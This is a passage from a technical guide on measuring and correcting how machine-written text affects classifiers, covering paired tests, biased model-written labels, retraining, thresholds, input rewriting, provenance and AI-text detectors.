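A team can measure how machine-made input affects a component by giving it human and machine versions of the same content. The results also help the team choose a remedy if the component needs one.

### A paired test, step by step

Suppose a phone company has a classifier that reads staff notes on customers' calls and picks a department. The company now wants a language model to write the notes. A reliable test of this change has six steps.

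1. Collect perhaps 400 notes that people certainly wrote. Notes from before 2022 are safe in that respect but may be out of date, so the company should also have some staff write new ones without a model's help. Otherwise the "human" half of the test may already contain machine text.
2. Have each candidate generator rewrite every note with the same facts, and have people check that the facts match. Differences in the results then can't come from easier or harder calls.
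3. Ask the same people to label both versions without telling them who wrote which. Copying the label from the original is cheaper, but it hides cases where the rewrite changed the right answer. A single group of annotators also avoids the problem in HateBench, where different people had labelled the human and machine texts.
4. Control for length. If a generator's notes are twice as long as the staff's, have the same generator write short ones too. Switching generators as well, as Huang and colleagues did in their length test, would change two things at once.
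5. Report error rates separately for people and for each generator, because a pooled score can hide one bad generator.
6. Run the whole chain on recorded calls and compare its choice of department with that of someone who listened to the call. The rewrites in step 2 keep the facts constant on purpose, so only this step can reveal facts that the model leaves out or gets wrong.

Suppose the classifier is right on both versions of 350 notes, on only the human version of 30, on only the machine version of 10, and on neither version of 10. Its accuracy is 95% on the human notes and 90% on the machine ones. If wording made no difference, the 40 notes it classified correctly in only one version should divide about evenly, and a split at least as uneven as 30 to 10 would occur by chance about 0.2% of the time.

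Labelling takes most of the effort. With 400 notes, a measured error rate of 10% has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. Testing five generators and the human originals with 400 notes each requires 2,400 labels, or 80 hours at two minutes per label.

Testing a chain of components also requires realistic material at the start. *RAG-TESTER* (2026) compares two sets of PDF files as test material for chatbots that answer questions from documents. Files that people picked from the internet triggered 13,450 failures, and files that GPT-5 Nano wrote triggered 8,183. The real files exposed more failures in all 24 configurations, so a team that tests only on generated documents may overestimate its system's reliability.

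### The trap of model-written labels

A language model used for labelling may share the errors of the system under test. This may have made an OpenAI model look better than it was in the HateBench replication, where GPT-5-mini, another OpenAI model, provided labels.

Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, measured the effect in search using data from the 2024 round of TREC, a long-running evaluation programme for search systems. They re-ranked the results of every participating system with Umbrela, a tool that prompts a language model to judge relevance. The re-ranking improved the results when measured with human labels. But when Umbrela also supplied the labels, twelve systems scored above 0.95 on the ranking metric NDCG, while the same systems scored only 0.68 to 0.72 with human labels. Umbrela and the human assessors disagreed about which system was better in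 18% of pairs of re-ranked systems, more than twice as often as for the original systems.

A model's labels can be unreliable even when they lead to the same overall rankings as human labels. Dietz and colleagues cite a study in which human and model scores ranked the systems identically, although agreement on individual labels ranged from 0.12 to 0.61. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) discusses earlier work reporting that models can also overrate irrelevant passages that contain the query's words.

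Dietz and colleagues recommend reserving one family of models for evaluation and recording every model version, though models from different companies may still share biases because their training data overlap. In a paired test, people should also label a random sample from each source. If the evaluation model mislabels 3% of the human-written notes and 9% of the machine-written ones, the team can account for that difference before attributing errors to the component.

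### Retraining

The remedies differ in what they change and what they require.

| Remedy | What it changes | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining on mixed data | The component | Labelled examples from each generator, again after each change |
| Thresholds by source | The score at which the component acts | A reliable record of the source, and labelled examples from each one |
| Rewriting inputs | The text that reaches the component | One or more language-model calls per input |
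| Provenance records | Nothing directly, but they allow separate error rates and thresholds | Cooperation from the upstream service |
| Monitoring input statistics | Nothing directly, but an alarm can prompt a new test | Stored statistics, and people to label samples |

Retraining works best when the new examples closely resemble the inputs in use. *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* describes a detector that sorts texts into human, machine and mixed. Its accuracy on unfamiliar subjects rose from 72.7% to 91.5% after further training on a small labelled set from those subjects.

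Variety in the training data may matter more than an exact match to the style of the expected inputs. In *Mind the Gap*, Zhang and Yu (2025) trained an Amazon classifier that identifies what a customer wants on 13,000 messages that customers had sent to human agents. They tested it on messages to chatbots, which were blunter and less grammatical. People wrote both kinds of message, so the study tests a change of style, not a change from human to machine authors. Training only on a model's terse rewrites of the messages lowered accuracy by 2.6%, even though the chatbot messages were also terse, and training only on polished rewrites lowered it by 1.8%. Training on the originals and both sets of rewrites raised it by 2.9%, though the larger training set may explain part of the gain.

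Regular retraining may seem to settle the matter, but it has to keep up with new generators. Ren and colleagues trained a detector on text from Llama 3.3, and it caught only 55% of the text from gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 on 5 March 2026, and Pangram's detector missed most of its abstracts until an update in May. (Pangram reported catching 99.5% of GPT-5.4's text at the time, and Ren and colleagues suggest that differences in prompts and text length might explain the gap.)

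Human writing changes too. When Ren and colleagues trained a detector on abstracts from 2010, it recognised 85.9% of human sentences from that year but 73.4% of those from 2020. Keeping a detector up to date requires recent text that is certain to be human-written. A company can pay people to write it, but Ren and colleagues point out that paid writing will differ from ordinary writing.

Retraining can also add a new bias. In one training mixture that Su and colleagues tested, half of the real news was machine-written and all the fake news was human-written. The resulting fake-news detector caught 79.9% of human-written fakes but only 20.4% of machine-written ones. Even when both classes were half machine-written, the detector did best on machine-written fakes and worst on human-written real news. Su and colleagues advise training on a smaller share of machine text than the team expects the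 detector to receive in use, or on human text alone if that share is unknown. Retrievers can acquire a similar bias. Most of those trained on Llama 2's rewrites came to favour machine text.

Ren and colleagues retrained their detector without new labels, using known human text and an unlabelled batch of current inputs. Human texts in the batch resemble the known ones, so whatever separates the two sets is probably machine text. The method caught text from new generators about as well as a detector trained on labelled examples of it, and training took about 20 minutes on one graphics processor. It depends on the machine texts in a batch being alike, and it only detects whether a text is machine-written. A spam filter would learn new wording from such a batch, but not which messages are spam.

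### Separate thresholds

A separate threshold for each source helps when a generator's style shifts all its scores by about the same amount. For example, subtracting 0.65 from e-rater's scores for GPT-4o's essays would correct their average. Such adjustments don't help if a generator's good and bad texts get the same scores.

Many modern classifiers give almost every text a score near 0 or 1, so moving the threshold changes little. When Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues raised the threshold on Pangram's detector from 0.4 to 0.6, the share of published abstracts from 2023 to 2025 that it flagged fell only from 15.8% to 14.9% (*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, 2026).

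Separate thresholds also let the same sentence pass from one source and fail from another. That may be acceptable between two services inside a company, but it is harder to defend when the sources are people, who then have a reason to hide that they used a model.

### Rewriting the input

Instead of changing the component, a team can have a language model rewrite unfamiliar inputs to be more like those the component was validated on. *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite* (Gupta, Blum and colleagues, 2023) describes an early version that undid changes attackers had made to fool a classifier. It improved accuracy on altered movie reviews by more than 4% over the best earlier defence and lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews by only 0.5%.

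O'Brien, Ng and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Black-box Robustness with In-Context Rewriting*, tested the idea on ordinary shifts. They trained classifiers for sentiment, toxic comments and news topics, then gave them unfamiliar data for the same tasks. For each input, a language model with seven billion parameters wrote four new versions, either as plain paraphrases or in the style of 16 training examples. The team ran the classifier on the original and the four versions and averaged its probabilities. The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, of a BERT-based classifier and of the rewriting model when it did the task itself.

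| Unfamiliar data | BERT alone | With plain paraphrases | With versions in the training style | Rewriting model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 52.1 | 55.2 | 57.2 | 50.6 |
| Toxic comments | 53.9 | 64.7 | 61.1 | 71.8 |
| News restyled as social posts | 88.6 | 89.0 | 89.7 | 80.5 |

Rewriting inputs in the training style raised accuracy by 4.5 points on average, and plain paraphrases did about as well. An upstream model can therefore improve a downstream component's results without changes to the component. Translating each input into German and back raised accuracy by 2.9 points without any training examples, so some of the gain probably comes from averaging over several wordings rather than from a more familiar style.

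The news data best isolate the effect of style, because the articles were the same ones on which BERT had scored 94.4% before the restyling. Rewriting recovered about a fifth of the accuracy BERT lost after the restyling. It raised the accuracy of T5, another small classifier, by 2.7 points but lowered that of Falcon, a larger language model, by 0.7 points. In the toxic-comment data, rewriting improved accuracy only on harmless comments, so a filter that used it would raise fewer false alarms but catch no more abuse.

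Rewriting every input takes a lot of compute, so O'Brien and colleagues also tried rewriting only those that BERT classified with low confidence. On the sentiment data, they rewrote 57% of the inputs and kept 4.3 of the 5.1 points gained by rewriting all of them. On the restyled news, they rewrote 4% and kept about half of the gain.

Zhang and Yu got the opposite result. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rewrite customers' messages to chatbots in the style of messages to human agents, and accuracy fell by 1.9%. Their classifier received only the rewritten message, so it couldn't use any detail lost in rewriting, while O'Brien and colleagues always kept the original among the five versions. Zhang and Yu's classifier was also a fine-tuned language model with seven billion parameters, closer in size to Falcon than to BERT.

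Whether rewriting is safe depends on which features the task needs. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) reports that a classifier that identifies an author's native language lost up to 0.263 in F1 when models rewrote scientific abstracts, because the rewriting removed the traces it relied on. Those traces would be noise to a topic classifier. Effects can differ even between ordinary tasks. *Automatic Correction of Writing Anomalies in Hausa Texts* (2025) reports that automatic correction restored a genre classifier's accuracy on error-filled text but made no difference to sentiment analysis.

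Rewriting can't repair concept shift. A plainer version of an invented bug report still describes a bug that doesn't exist.

### Provenance records and monitoring

A provenance record shows where an input came from. In a chain of services, each one can attach its generator's name and version, the prompt, the date, and a note of any human editing. This takes little effort, and it lets the team calculate error rates by source and trace a sudden rise in errors to a particular update.

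Records are much less reliable when outsiders supply the text. Isley and colleagues studied a master's programme whose applicants had to sign a statement that, from 2023, ruled out generative AI. Most applicants in 2025 still submitted at least one essay that a detector flagged.

Monitoring means tracking simple statistics of the input, such as its length and vocabulary, and the share of inputs that the component blocks. The harmful-message filter in the worked example blocked 13.5% of 10,000 human messages. If it received that many each day, the share would rarely fall outside 12.5% to 14.5% by chance. The shares for generators A and B are far outside that range, so either would set off an alarm, even though the filter's total errors rose only with B. After an alarm, it is therefore sensible to have people label a few hundred recent inputs before anyone changes the threshold.

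### Detecting machine text and routing it separately

When there is no record of the source, a team could use a detector to send human text to the old component and machine text to one built for it. This requires a reliable detector, and the best ones are now very good on clean cases. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, tested detectors on 36,427 documents from 24 public collections. Pangram 4.1, whose maker employs one of the researchers, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon each caught 97% of fully machine-written texts. Among 9,687 English texts known to be written by people, Pangram flagged none as machine-written and Gemini flagged one.

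With no errors in 9,687 texts, the true false-alarm rate on such texts is probably below about 0.03%. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports that Pangram and another commercial detector, GPTZero, flagged none of 200 human texts. That is consistent with such a low rate, but a sample this small can't rule out a rate as high as 1.5%. These results apply to the kinds of text tested. Desai and colleagues excluded all non-English text and any web pages that might contain machine translation.

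Other detectors can fail badly on unfamiliar human writing. In *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (July 2026), researchers trained a RoBERTa-based detector on nine of ten subject areas and tested it on the tenth, leaving out each area in turn. The detector gave 60.4% of human texts from the unseen areas a machine probability of at least 0.95. Its confidence was a poor guide to its accuracy, because 99.4% of its predictions on human and machine texts were nearly certain and only 69% of those were right.

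Adding training data from other collections didn't close the gap. Adapting the detector with ten labelled examples of each kind from the new area helped somewhat. With the threshold set to flag 1% of human texts, the adapted detector caught 62.5% of machine texts, up from 58.8%, and combining the original and adapted versions raised this to 69.0%.

A detector with this false-alarm rate would send most human texts down the machine route. If 240 of 1,000 texts were machine-written and the detector caught all of them, it would also misroute 459 of the 760 human texts, so about two-thirds of the texts on the machine route would be human.

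Such failures aren't limited to one language or model. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026), a study of Russian text, reports a 31% false-alarm rate on one genre absent from the detector's training data. Under its analysis plan, the team may not treat a detector's score as the probability that a machine wrote the text unless they first check the score against representative examples and watch for drift.

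Mixed text is harder to route because it is unclear where it should go. Karr and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash improve the prose of 642 published abstracts. Pangram flagged 64% of the revised abstracts from 2013–2015 and 80% of those from 2023–2025, while GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%, respectively. Neither flagged any of the unrevised abstracts from 2013–2015. Among unrevised recent abstracts, Pangram flagged 2% in chemistry and 27% in theology. Some of these abstracts' authors had probably used a model, so the figures aren't pure error rates, but a router using Pangram would treat the two fields very differently.

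The definition of machine text also varies. In the collections that Desai and colleagues used, any model-edited human text counted as machine text, even when the edit changed only about 2% of the words. Pangram applies that label only when the editing exceeds a threshold. Neither definition was designed to predict whether a particular spam filter will make a mistake.

Whether a machine wrote a text can also be the wrong basis for excluding it. Druck and Smith considered filtering AI-written pages out of a chatbot's search results to keep its answers from collapsing onto the same few items. In June 2026, 42.7% of the pages that ChatGPT cited for their questions were AI-written, so the filter would have removed a large part of its sources. In their simulations, a model's own articles had more influence than other AI-written pages, so most of the removed pages would not have been the main cause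 of the collapse.

Routing by origin therefore makes most sense when text is either fully human-written or fully machine-written and a paired test has shown a large gap in errors. In other cases, a team could train the router on labelled examples of the component's mistakes. That router would send a long, oddly formatted message for extra checks regardless of whether a person or a model wrote it.

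### When to replace a component

Replacing the component is better when most of the traffic lies outside its range and a general-purpose model handles that traffic well. In O'Brien and colleagues' toxicity test, the language model that did the rewriting was right on 71.8% of unfamiliar comments, compared with 64.7% for BERT with plain paraphrases. On familiar comments, BERT with paraphrases was right on 90.6% and the language model on 76.3%. If those rates held in use, the language model would be more accurate overall once about two-thirds of the comments were unfamiliar. The test used a small language model from 2023, so a current one would probably overtake BERT at a lower share of unfamiliar comments.

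Replacing a component can also save money. At standard prices, Desai and colleagues put the cost of checking 1,000 documents for AI authorship at $27 with GPT-6.1 Sol and $376 with Pangram, and the two had similar accuracy.

Sometimes a component has to be replaced because its supplier withdraws it. Perspective, the Google service that several hate speech studies used as a detector, will close on 31 December 2026, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. It will offer no direct help with moving to another service, so each platform that relies on it has to choose and test a replacement.

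When text no longer contains the information a component needs, the component must be given a different input. After ChatGPT's arrival, tailored proposals on Freelancer.com stopped predicting good work, and retraining on proposals cannot restore that link. An employer would have to score something else, such as a worker's record or a short paid task. Similarly, a software project can have a program run the steps in a bug report, since a real bug will appear whether a person or a machine wrote the report.
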